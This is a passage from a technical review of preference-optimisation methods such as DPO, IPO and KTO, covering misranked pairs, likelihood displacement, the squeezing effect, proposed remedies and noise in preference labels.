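Chen and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 gives the exact loss at which a ranking comes right. Let c be the reference model's error on a pair, log q(B) − log q(A), measured in units of log-probability (nats). The reward margin is then

m = β × (log p(A) − log p(B) + c)

The trained model ranks the pair correctly when log p(A) is at least as high as log p(B), which happens when m is at least βc. Putting that margin into the DPO loss gives the theorem:

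the ranking is correct if and only if DPO loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

The table works this out for β = 0.1. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5.

| Reference model's error, c | Margin needed | Loss needed | DPO's weight at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 20 nats | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 nats | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

An error of 20 nats is small for long answers. Spread over 300 tokens, it is a difference of about 7% in each token's probability. Yet when the reference model misranks a pair by 20 nats, the loss on that pair must fall by more than four-fifths before the trained model ranks it correctly. A pair that the reference model ranks correctly by 20 nats stays correct unless its loss rises above 2.13.

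The theorem follows directly from the definitions, so it cannot show that training will fail to reach the required loss. The last column suggests why training often fails to reach it. With an error of 50 nats, DPO's weight on the pair has fallen to about a seventy-fifth of its starting value by the time the ranking changes. Both kinds of neglect can therefore affect a badly misranked pair in turn, since DPO makes progress on the pair but largely stops correcting it before the ranking changes.

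IPO has a firmer limit. At β = 0.1, its target margin of 1/2 means shifting the log-probability gap between the two answers by only 5 nats. Chen and colleagues prove that a perfect IPO fit leaves the wrong answer more likely if it started more than 5 nats ahead.

### Whether DPO should reverse these rankings

There is an obvious objection to all this. DPO's goal includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so nobody should expect it to reverse every ranking that the reference model gets wrong. Chen and colleagues answer by calculating how many rankings perfect training would reverse with the penalty in place. If a share s of raters prefers A, the ideal model satisfies

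p(A)/p(B) = q(A)/q(B) × (s/(1 − s))^(1/β)

This ideal model ranks A first when s is greater than σ(βc). With β = 0.1, it would reverse a 5-nat error if more than 62% of raters preferred A, a 20-nat error if more than 88% did, and a 50-nat error if more than 99.3% did. No realistic level of agreement would reverse the 457.6-nat error on the VPN pair.

Chen and colleagues applied the formula to AlpacaFarm, a dataset that records the individual votes of four raters. They did not know every model's β, so they tried values from 0.01 to 10. Zephyr's actual ranking accuracy was 42%, compared with a median idealised accuracy of 99%. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 40% and 93%. They concluded that the penalty accounts for little of the shortfall.

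These idealised figures are probably too high. When all four raters agreed, Chen and colleagues treated the preference as about 99.9% certain, which at β = 0.1 is enough to reverse an error of 69 nats. But four raters would also agree about half the time if the true preference were 84%, which is enough to reverse an error of only 17 nats. The results for large β also seem inconsistent with the formula. At β = 10, even a 99.9% preference reverses an error of only 0.7 nats, so perfect training should leave Zephyr close to its reference model's 42%, but the lowest idealised figure reported for Zephyr on this measure is 90%. Chen and colleagues' reply is still plausible for small β, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

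Length is a further complication, because every added token lowers an answer's probability. A long paragraph will almost always be less likely than "You're welcome", even in a model that reliably gives long, helpful replies, because the model spreads its probability over very many possible wordings. Chen and colleagues noticed that the hard pairs were much longer than the easy ones. Averaging log-probability per token raised most models' scores on the HH-RLHF test set from about 46% to between 50% and 53%. They warn that the averaged score may mean little in practice, because it is unclear how to generate text from length-averaged probabilities.

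Ranking accuracy can count a pair as wrong only because the preferred response is longer. Reward accuracy avoids much of this problem because length lowers the response's probability under both the trained model and the reference model, so most of the effect cancels in the ratio p/q. But reward accuracy can count a pair as correct when the model still ranks it wrongly, as in the worked example.

The hardest pairs appear to fail both tests. Chen and colleagues list three HH-RLHF pairs with reference errors above 400 nats. At the best checkpoint, the DPO losses on these pairs, averaged over three runs, were 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95. A loss above 0.693 means a negative reward margin. If the three runs were alike, the VPN pair, with a loss of 3.05, had a margin of about −3 and a weight of 0.95, so DPO weighted it heavily while its probabilities moved the wrong way. Three examples prove little, but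 they suggest more clearly than the overall ranking figures that DPO can weight a pair heavily without learning to rank it correctly.

### Better rankings can come with worse answers

Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. While training Pythia-2.8B with DPO, they collected 500 responses at successive checkpoints and measured the win rate by having GPT-4 compare them with the reference model's. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but as the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling, so this was not ordinary overfitting.

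Chen and colleagues then varied the reference model's influence by multiplying its term in the loss by values from 0 to 2. With a multiplier of 1.25 or more, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. They suspect that pushing the margin too far damages the general writing ability a model acquires in pretraining. If so, a method that corrected every misranked pair might produce a worse model.

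An example in *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows how a model can rank answers well but still generate bad ones. Suppose one answer is slightly better than a second, and a third is far worse than both. The reference model never generates the third, so it never appears in the training pairs. A model can then lower its DPO loss by raising the probability of the first answer relative to the second, while giving most of its probability to the third.

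The same split appears in newer models. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) tested several methods that learn from ranked lists of answers, using Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Every method improved the models' ability to recover the correct order of the answers. But PL-DPO, which extends DPO to ranked lists, won only 48.57% of comparisons with the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model, though it won 68.91% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

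### When the model cannot represent the preferences

DPO can rank answers wrongly even with unlimited data from a perfectly consistent preference model. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, trace this to the method's derivation, which assumes that a model can represent any set of probabilities. Real models have a limited number of parameters, shared across all their answers, so raising one answer's probability may force another's down. In that case DPO fits the closest rewards that the model can express, and the most frequent comparisons in the data have the most influence on which rewards are closest.

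Their example has three answers and a model with a single adjustable parameter, θ. Raising θ makes the middling answer more likely and the best answer less likely. Suppose β is 2 and nearly every comparison in the data is between the middling answer and the worst one. If the reward gap between those two is 1, the middling answer wins 73% of the time, and DPO matches this by setting θ to 0.5.

| Answer | True reward | Relative weight in the model | Probability before DPO | Probability after DPO |
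|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | e^(−θ) | 33% | 19% |
| Middling | 2 | e^θ | 33% | 51% |
| Worst | 1 | 1 | 33% | 31% |

The average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. If most of the comparisons had been between the best and middling answers, θ would have fallen and the average reward would have risen. RLHF with an accurate reward model would also have lowered θ, because it optimises the reward across everything the model writes, regardless of how often each pair appears in a dataset.

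A one-parameter model exaggerates the problem. Gopalan and colleagues note that a preference dataset usually contains far fewer pairs than the model has parameters, and in the random-label test, a 1.4-billion-parameter model was able to fit arbitrary labels on its training pairs. A lack of capacity therefore probably does not explain the misranked training pairs that Chen and colleagues counted, though it may matter more for answers outside the training set.

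Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each answer in the training set an extra adjustable number, δ:

AuxDPO loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B) + δ(A) − δ(B)) + penalty

The extra numbers can account for preferences that the model cannot represent, so training does not have to distort the model's other answers to fit those preferences. The penalty keeps the numbers close to values that would leave the ideal RLHF solution unchanged. Without the penalty, the numbers could account for every preference, and the model would learn nothing.

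Their experiments also come closest to repeating the ranking test on newer models. They checked whether each model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one on RewardBench 2, a set of pairs for testing reward models. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the model before preference training.

| Model | DPO, trained on UltraFeedback | AuxDPO, trained on UltraFeedback | DPO, trained on other RewardBench 2 pairs |
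|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +14.31 | +32.44 | +56.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +14.11 | +43.27 | +77.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −8.16 | +18.36 | +55.10 |

DPO can improve rankings on new pairs when they resemble the training data. This does not contradict the 10% figure, because Gopalan and colleagues do not report how many of the pairs each model initially misranked it ranked correctly after training. AuxDPO's advantage is consistent with their theory, but its extra adjustable variables could also help for other reasons.

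### When easy negatives outnumber hard ones

Some losses do neglect hard negatives by giving them too little weight. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, studied language models that recommend a user's next song, book or game. The preferred answer is the item that the user chose, and the negatives come from the many items that the user did not. A method called DMPO compares the chosen item with the average of k negatives:

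DMPO loss = −log σ(r(A) − average of r(B₁), …, r(Bₖ))

Because the loss uses the negatives' average reward margin, they all share a single weight. Suppose that fourteen negatives each have a margin of 5 and a fifteenth, the hard one, has a margin of −5. The average margin is 4.33, so the shared weight is 0.013, and each negative receives a fifteenth of that. The hard negative would have a weight of 0.993 if it were in its own DPO pair.

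Hu and colleagues classed a negative as hard if the current model gave it a higher probability than the chosen item. During DMPO training, the share of hard negatives rose from 6.3% to 7.6%, while the loss fell because easy negatives became even less likely. Recommendations also got worse when the model trained on more negatives. On a music dataset, it picked the right item out of 21 candidates 63.3% of the time with three negatives per example, but only 58.5% with fifteen.

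DynamicPO trains only on the negatives to which the model assigns a higher likelihood than the chosen item. If there are none, it uses the most likely group of negatives instead. On average it kept 3.4 of the fifteen negatives, and accuracy rose to 66.6%. DynamicPO also adjusts β for each negative, but the selection accounted for most of the gain. Accuracy fell back to 58.8% without the selection, but only to 65.9% without the β adjustment.

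The damage depends on how a loss combines its negatives. S-DPO, another method for multiple negatives, improved steadily from 63.9% with one negative to 67.5% with nineteen. Hu and colleagues suggest that S-DPO may already give less weight to negatives that the model separates well. Standard DPO has only one negative per pair and weights each pair separately, so easy pairs cannot reduce a hard pair's weight. Their updates can still outweigh the hard pair's update when they move the shared parameters in another direction.

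### What KTO leaves unlearned

KTO's formula gives very little weight to negatives that have moved far in the wrong direction, but it is not clear how many of them stay uncorrected in practice. Comparisons with DPO usually report only overall scores. *Bathys* (2026), a project to build search agents, trained models with KTO and DPO on the same pool of search attempts, which included hard negatives. The KTO model did better on the project's target measures, which is weak evidence that KTO's low weights don't do serious harm. However, KTO was given single labelled attempts, while DPO's pairs were built from representative failures, so the two methods may not have learned from the same negatives.

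A direct test could use Chen and colleagues' design. Researchers would group the undesirable answers by their probability under the reference model, train with KTO, and record how far the answers' probability fell in each group.

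## What lowering one answer's probability does to the others

Training can lower the probability of a rejected answer and still make the model worse. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt sum to one, so whatever the rejected answer loses must go to other answers. DPO's loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the two answers in a pair, so it doesn't determine whether the lost probability goes to the preferred answer or to one that no rater has seen.

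### Pushing down one output out of four

A language model chooses each token in two steps. It computes a score for every possible token, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how a negative example changes the logits in the simplest case, where only the model's last layer learns. If a step of size s pushes down output y, then

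logit of y falls by s × (1 − p(y))

logit of any other output i rises by s × p(i)

Lowering one answer's probability raises the logit of every other output in proportion to the probability that output already has. But the softmax divides by the new total, so an output gains probability only if its logit rises by more than roughly a weighted average of all the logit changes.

The table shows how one step with s = 1 changes the probabilities of four invented outputs. In one case the step lowers the probability of the most likely output, and in the other it lowers that of the least likely. Both cases start from the same probabilities.

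| Output | Before | After pushing down W | After pushing down Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 60% | 43.9% | 68.3% |
| X | 30% | 44.2% | 25.3% |
| Y | 9% | 10.8% | 6.2% |
| Z | 1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Lowering the probability of W frees 16 percentage points, and all three other outputs gain. When Z is lowered instead, it frees less than one point, yet W gains more than eight, mostly from X and Y, which were not negative examples. If X were the preferred answer, it would lose almost five points from an update meant to lower Z.

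These figures cover only the negative half of a DPO update. If X and Z are competing for the same position in the same text, the positive half raises X's logit and the other terms in the two halves cancel, as Ren and Sutherland acknowledge. With the same step size, X rises from 30% to 54% and W falls to 40%. In full-length answers, the cancellation is exact only up to the point where the two texts diverge. After that, the model predicts the rejected answer's tokens in contexts that the preferred answer does not contain, so the positive half offsets the negative half's effects less reliably. Ren and Sutherland expect the negative half to dominate when the contexts are dissimilar, but leave the detailed interaction to future work.

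### The squeezing effect

The last column of the table shows what Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. For a single negative step in this simple model, they prove that the targeted output loses probability and that the most likely of the other outputs gains it. The effect also tends to be stronger when the model concentrates its probability on a few outputs and when the targeted output was already unlikely, though they do not prove this in general. In a test with 50 outputs, they applied a negative step to one with a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The probability of the most likely output rose sharply, and even the next most likely outputs lost probability.

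Offline DPO often meets both conditions, because a pretrained model usually concentrates its probability on a few next tokens and the rejected answers in a fixed dataset may come from people or other models. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, likewise links squeezing to "easy negatives", answers to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO gives little weight to pairs with a wide margin, but the paper argues that this is often not enough to restrain the update.

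Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, training each on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text. All of these fell as DPO continued. To find out where the probability had gone, they took the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred answer and added these up. In one run, this total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The model was giving much more probability to the tokens it ranked highest, whether or not they made a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why models sometimes start repeating phrases after DPO.

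A 2026 measurement found the same pattern. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M with DPO on HH-RLHF and recorded these average changes in log-probability:

| Type of output | Change |
|---|---|
| Preferred answers | −11.90 |
| Rejected answers | −26.35 |
| Unrelated answers | −27.55 |
| The model's most likely output | +5.85 |

The gap between preferred and rejected answers widened by 14.45, so the run went well by DPO's standard. But a fall of 11.90 in log-probability makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely. Unrelated answers, which do not appear in the loss, fell even further than the rejected ones.

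Other models behaved differently. On the same dataset, the preferred answers fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, they rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

### When the two answers are nearly alike

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* for a fall in the average log-probability of preferred answers while the preference loss also falls. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Squeezing is one possible cause of displacement, but some later papers treat the two as the same thing, including *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

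Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long answers, or the supervised fine-tuning that comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues ran an experiment that avoided most of these factors. In each run, they used DPO to train a model on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answers were one token long. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

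| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of "yes" |

The result in the last row is benign, since the model still agrees with the statement. But in the first row, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to say "Yes". Similar falls in probability occurred in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning, and when IPO was used instead of DPO.

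In all these runs, both tokens compete for the same position, so the simple softmax calculation predicts that the preferred one's probability will rise. The calculation fails because it assumes that only the last layer is trained. A model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and has another list for each token. A token's logit measures how well its list aligns with the hidden embedding. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction from "Never" to "No", which also changes the logit of every other token whose list has a component in that direction.

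Suppose "No" and "Never" differ only along a line that runs from negative to affirmative words, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at 2. Moving the hidden embedding half a unit toward the affirmative end changes the logit of "Never" by −1.5, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +1.

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 85% | 52% |
| Never (rejected) | 5% | 2% |
| Yes | 10% | 46% |

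"No" is now further ahead of "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has gained most of the probability the other two lost. This simplified example leaves out the changes training also makes to the tokens' own lists, which favour "No".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. If H(A) is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings at every position in answer A, then

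CHES = H(A)·H(B) − |H(A)|²

The CHES score has the same form as the earlier condition for one small DPO step, where the preferred answer becomes less likely when g_A·g_B exceeds |g_A|². CHES replaces the gradients with sums of hidden embeddings, which take much less computation. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly, and the theory predicts that training on such a pair will lower the preferred answer's probability.

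To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained models separately on five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its preferred answers fell. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred answers became more likely. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and a comparison of only their final hidden embeddings, did not predict the falls. A pair whose answers look alike to a reader therefore won't necessarily make the preferred answer less likely.

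Part of CHES's success may come from length. In current models, nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive, so a long rejected answer tends to raise the score. The rejected answer was often the longer of the two in high-scoring pairs and the shorter in low-scoring pairs. A longer rejected answer also adds more downward updates, which could lower the preferred answer's probability even if the two answers were not especially alike.

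### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could do harm in a realistic setting. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more of them. For each unsafe prompt, the model wrote two answers. A judge model classified each as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them.

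DPO lowered the models' refusal rates when it was meant to raise them. On the training prompts, Gemma's rate dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals. Training therefore lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, and some of that probability went to answers that complied with the request.

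These pairs are near-ties, and choosing the preferred refusal at random gave similar results. Training on a pair with an arbitrary label can therefore do harm. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also describes pairs with a weak or ambiguous signal as a source of displacement when DPO-style training forces a wider gap between the probabilities of their answers.

When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the rates dropped again beyond that, so the filter has to discard at least 85% of the data. It mostly removed pairs whose answers were of the same type, so a simpler rule that kept only pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer might work nearly as well here. Such a rule would be harder to apply to ordinary chat data,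 where answers rarely fall into two clear types.

### Which negatives are dangerous

The two accounts differ on which preference pairs cause the most harm. Squeezing is worst when the rejected answer already has a very low probability under the model, while displacement by similarity is worst when the model represents the two answers almost identically, however likely they are.

| Pair | Risk from squeezing | Risk from similarity |
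|---|---|---|
| Unlikely rejected answer, unlike the preferred one | High | Low |
| Unlikely rejected answer, similar to the preferred one | High | High |
| Likely rejected answer, similar to the preferred one | Low | High |
| Likely rejected answer, unlike the preferred one | Low | Low |

The first row is typical of a fixed dataset in which another model wrote the rejected answers. The squeezing account gives a reason to use fresh answers instead, sampled from the current model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that these are more likely to lie where the model is already confident, so lowering their probability causes less squeezing. This may be one reason online training tends to beat offline training.

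The refusal experiment belongs in the third row. The model had written both answers itself, so squeezing should have been mild, yet the refusal rates collapsed. Fresh sampling can make this second problem more common, because two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often similar. It therefore remedies only squeezing, and developers who use it still need to check that the paired answers differ enough to be worth comparing.

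The squeezing account and the account based on similar representations also conflict over near-miss negatives. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer is relatively safe under the first account if the model already gives that answer a fairly high probability, but risky under the second if the model represents it much like the right answer. Both conditions could hold for a right and a wrong software call that differ by one parameter. The tokens before that parameter cancel out of DPO's loss, but where the calls differ, the model could still shift probability to a third value that is also wrong.

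Results on UltraFeedback give some evidence about whether similarity or squeezing matters more in fixed datasets. The dataset's answers came from other models, so squeezing should be strong, but CHES still predicted how far the probability of the preferred answers fell. This favours similarity as the explanation for that fall, subject to the reservation about length. Similarity does not explain why unrelated answers fell so far in Pythia-410M, whereas squeezing does. Neither team varied similarity and probability independently, so it is not yet known how much each contributes to an ordinary DPO run.

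*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a third explanation, which is that displacement occurs because DPO's loss never accounts for the answers outside its pairs. It adds a penalty designed to keep each pair's total probability constant. This explains why displacement can happen, while the other two explanations predict which pairs it will affect.

### Remedies and their costs

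The most direct remedy adds a term that rewards the model for making the preferred answer likely:

loss = DPO loss − α log p(A)

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues) shows why α is hard to set. DPO's upward pull on the preferred answer, β × σ(−m), shrinks as the margin m grows, while the new term's pull stays constant at α. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the new term is 20 times as strong at the start of training, and the ratio rises as the margin grows. In a test on 1% of UltraFeedback, repeated 100 times, the new term pushed the preferred answers towards a probability of 100% and moved the model far from its reference. *Rethinking DPO* calculates that with α at 0.1 or below, the loss keeps much the same flaw as plain DPO.

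Adding a likelihood term can also stop the probability of the preferred answers from falling without making it rise. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combined such a term with a length-normalised form of DPO. The preferred answers' reward stayed between −0.072 and +0.052 while the rejected answers' reward fell to −14.2, so almost all the separation still came from pushing the rejected answers down. In the refusal experiment, the added term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering by CHES raised the refusal rates more.

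DPO-Positive, or DPOP, intervenes only when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. It replaces DPO's margin with

m = r(A) − r(B) − λ × max(0, −r(A))

In the earlier case where A fell from −40 to −42 and B from −35 to −41, DPO's margin was 0.4. The implicit reward of A is −0.2, so with λ = 2 DPOP's penalty is also 0.4, and the margin returns to zero. Widening the gap by lowering both answers therefore brings no benefit here. But once A is back at its original probability, the penalty is zero and DPOP behaves exactly like DPO, so training can reduce the loss by lowering B alone. In a small simulation with four possible answers per prompt, DPOP protected the preferred answers from losing probability, but in one case it hardly raised them, and some answers outside the training pairs gained probability instead.

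Bounded DPO, or BDPO, limits what the model can gain by lowering the rejected answer. *Rethinking DPO* replaces p(B) in the loss with a mixture of the trained and reference models:

mix(B) = λp(B) + (1 − λ)q(B)

With λ = 0.5, the mixture's probability for B cannot fall below half of q(B). At β = 0.1, lowering p(B) to zero therefore adds only 0.069 to the margin, and any further increase must come from raising p(A). The paper also proves that, for a single pair and a loss that falls at every step, p(A) cannot drop below (1 − λ)q(A), which here is half its original probability.

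| Model and test | DPO | DPO with likelihood term | DPOP | BDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction-following | 25.25 | 25.95 | 26.46 | 27.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-following | 72.73 | 73.53 | 72.46 | 74.28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, school maths | 27.45 | 26.91 | 29.04 | 29.95 |

BDPO came first each time, but by small margins and with only one run per setting. The bound also weakens the correction when a negative needs a large one. Once B has fallen to 5% of its original probability, BDPO pushes it down only about a twentieth as hard as it pushes A up. That is a drop of only 3 units of log-probability, so if B started 20 units above A, most of the remaining correction would have to come from making A more likely.

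Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gradient-Gated DPO, weakens the push only on rejected answers that are already unlikely. It multiplies r(B) in DPO's margin by a gate:

g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

where s is the rejected answer's typical probability per token, calculated as a geometric mean. At s = 0.15 the gate is 0.92, so the rejected answer gets nearly its full push. At 0.10 the gate is 0.5, and at 0.05 it is 0.08. A second version of the gate looks at the answer's least likely tokens instead, and never falls below 0.44 at the default setting. Because a small gate also slows the growth of the margin, DPO's weight stays higher for longer and the preferred answer keeps receiving an upward push.

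The next table compares methods on Pythia-410M and HH-RLHF, again as changes in log-probability.

| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO, typical token | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, least likely tokens | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

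Gating stopped the probability of preferred answers from falling in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. It also made the gap between preferred and rejected answers much smaller, which could matter if the rejected answers are actually harmful. Cal-DPO, which pulls implicit rewards towards fixed targets, gets most of the same benefit without a gate, and IPO does too, to a lesser extent. These results suggest that much of the improvement comes from limiting how far the gap widens.

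There is little evidence yet that gated models write better answers. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred them in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%, but each comparison used the same 30 prompts, too few to distinguish a 52% win rate from a tie. The gate also depends on a threshold that works better for some models than others, and it would probably not have helped in the refusal experiment. The model itself generated the rejected answers in that experiment, so most of them had a high enough probability to leave the gate open.

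Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to add the rejected answers to the supervised fine-tuning data alongside the preferred ones. This makes the rejected answers more likely before DPO begins, so DPO no longer pushes down answers the model was already unlikely to give. In a test with Qwen1.5-1.8B, this made the model slightly worse at first. After four rounds of DPO, though, it won 69% of comparisons with the ordinary method according to GPT-3.5 and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. When Mouiche and Bahi tried the remedy on Pythia-410M, the preferred answers still fell by 12.20. The remedy also has a drawback if the rejected answers are dangerous, because it first teaches the model to write them.

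### How the effect changes during training

The squeezing analysis describes a single update, but a training run consists of thousands, and the positive and negative halves of these updates interact. Wang and colleagues argue that extending the one-step analysis to a whole run can mislead. They compared the two halves of DPO's update using endpoint probing, which scores each half at each checkpoint against the gradient that would make the finished model's answers more likely. A positive score means that the half was moving the model towards its final state. The scores matched the actual effect of single training steps almost perfectly.

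For NPO, which trains on negative examples alone, the scores were positive at every checkpoint tested. Lowering the probability of those examples was enough to steer the model steadily towards particular alternatives, though the loss specified none. This fits the squeezing account, and Wang and colleagues note similar findings for reasoning models trained only on wrong answers.

With DPO, by contrast, the negative half of the loss at first moved the model away from its final answers on prompts unlike its training data, and only later towards them. Wang and colleagues tested whether this early opposition was harmful by removing the negative half early in training. In a separate run, they removed the positive half later in training, when it was the half moving the model away from its final answers. Both changes lowered the win rate. They conclude that each half usefully restrains the other,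 though removing half of a loss might well do damage for other reasons too.

They also examined two on-policy (online) methods. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected and lowers that of tokens that led to a worse one. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares several answers to the same prompt. In both methods, the positive half moved the model towards its final answers and the negative half opposed this movement throughout training, without the later reversal seen in DPO.

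The four-output example suggests a reason. On-policy negatives are usually outputs that already have high probability under the model, like W, and lowering their probability spreads it over the alternatives instead of concentrating it on the most likely one. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that negative updates keep the model exploring, but point out that they cannot tell from their scores whether it finds better answers as a result.

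They used these findings to vary the strength of the negative half during training. Their version of DPO starts with the positive half alone and gradually shifts to the negative half. For PPO and GRPO, they tried several schedules for weakening or strengthening the negative updates. The adjusted methods scored higher than the originals on every model and task tested. However, the schedules for PPO and GRPO differed between settings, so there is no single rule yet for how strongly to weight negative examples at each stage.

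## Whether hard-to-learn examples are mislabelled ones

KTO nearly stops correcting an answer once training has moved its implicit reward a long way in the wrong direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this can be an advantage, because human feedback is noisy and mislabelled examples tend to be hard to learn, so a loss that skips hard examples avoids fitting the noise. The label may be wrong if an answer marked desirable has a very low implicit reward, or if one marked undesirable has a very high implicit reward.

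They also warn that KTO would skip hard but correctly labelled examples, which a model may need to learn from. They therefore expect DPO to work better on preference data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to work better otherwise. They attribute KTO's good results on public datasets, including UltraFeedback, to noise in the data, but did not measure how much there was.

### How noisy the labels are

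*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated error rates with Cleanlab, which flags labels that a trained classifier confidently contradicts. Cleanlab flagged 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP, a dataset built from votes on Reddit, but only 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 3.6% of HelpSteer and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. Human labelling does not explain the gap, because people also labelled HelpSteer.

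The two high figures probably overstate the error rate. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers won, while the other three datasets score each answer separately. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 HH-RLHF samples, about twice the number of pairs, so they seem to have assessed each answer on its own. A mediocre answer wins against a poor one and loses against a good one, so a classifier cannot predict its label from that answer alone. Cleanlab would count many of these labels as errors. It also assumes that a label that is hard for a model to predict is probably wrong, which is part of what has to be shown for KTO's argument to hold.

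Comparing whole pairs gives a higher estimate of mislabelling in UltraFeedback than Cleanlab does. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports that an independent reward model agreed with the dataset's choice about 75% of the time, and that human agreement was 59–68%. Removing the disputed pairs improved DPO on almost every benchmark, for both a Llama and a Qwen model. However, a disputed label may not be wrong, because many UltraFeedback pairs are near-ties.

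People can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair. Annotators disagreed on 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a prompt with more than one reasonable reading. Errors in the answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, or between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset. These figures come from small, hand-classified samples and leave out any error that every annotator missed, but they suggest that mistakes are much less common than disagreement.

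The same person may also give different answers at different times. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons within and between sessions. The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some had moved to a simpler rule based on fewer facts, while others seemed to vary at random. If someone has changed their mind for a good reason, the old label was correct when they gave it.

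*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) finds similar instability in PluriHarms, a 2026 AI safety dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts with equivalent meanings, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In the older PRISM dataset, another annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call such ratings "non-attitudes", meaning responses from people who have no real opinion to report. These figures support the claim that feedback is noisy, though none of them is a flip rate. They give less support to the idea that much of the noise consists of clear preferences recorded backwards,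 the kind of error a model could most easily recognise.

### When a wrong label is hard to learn

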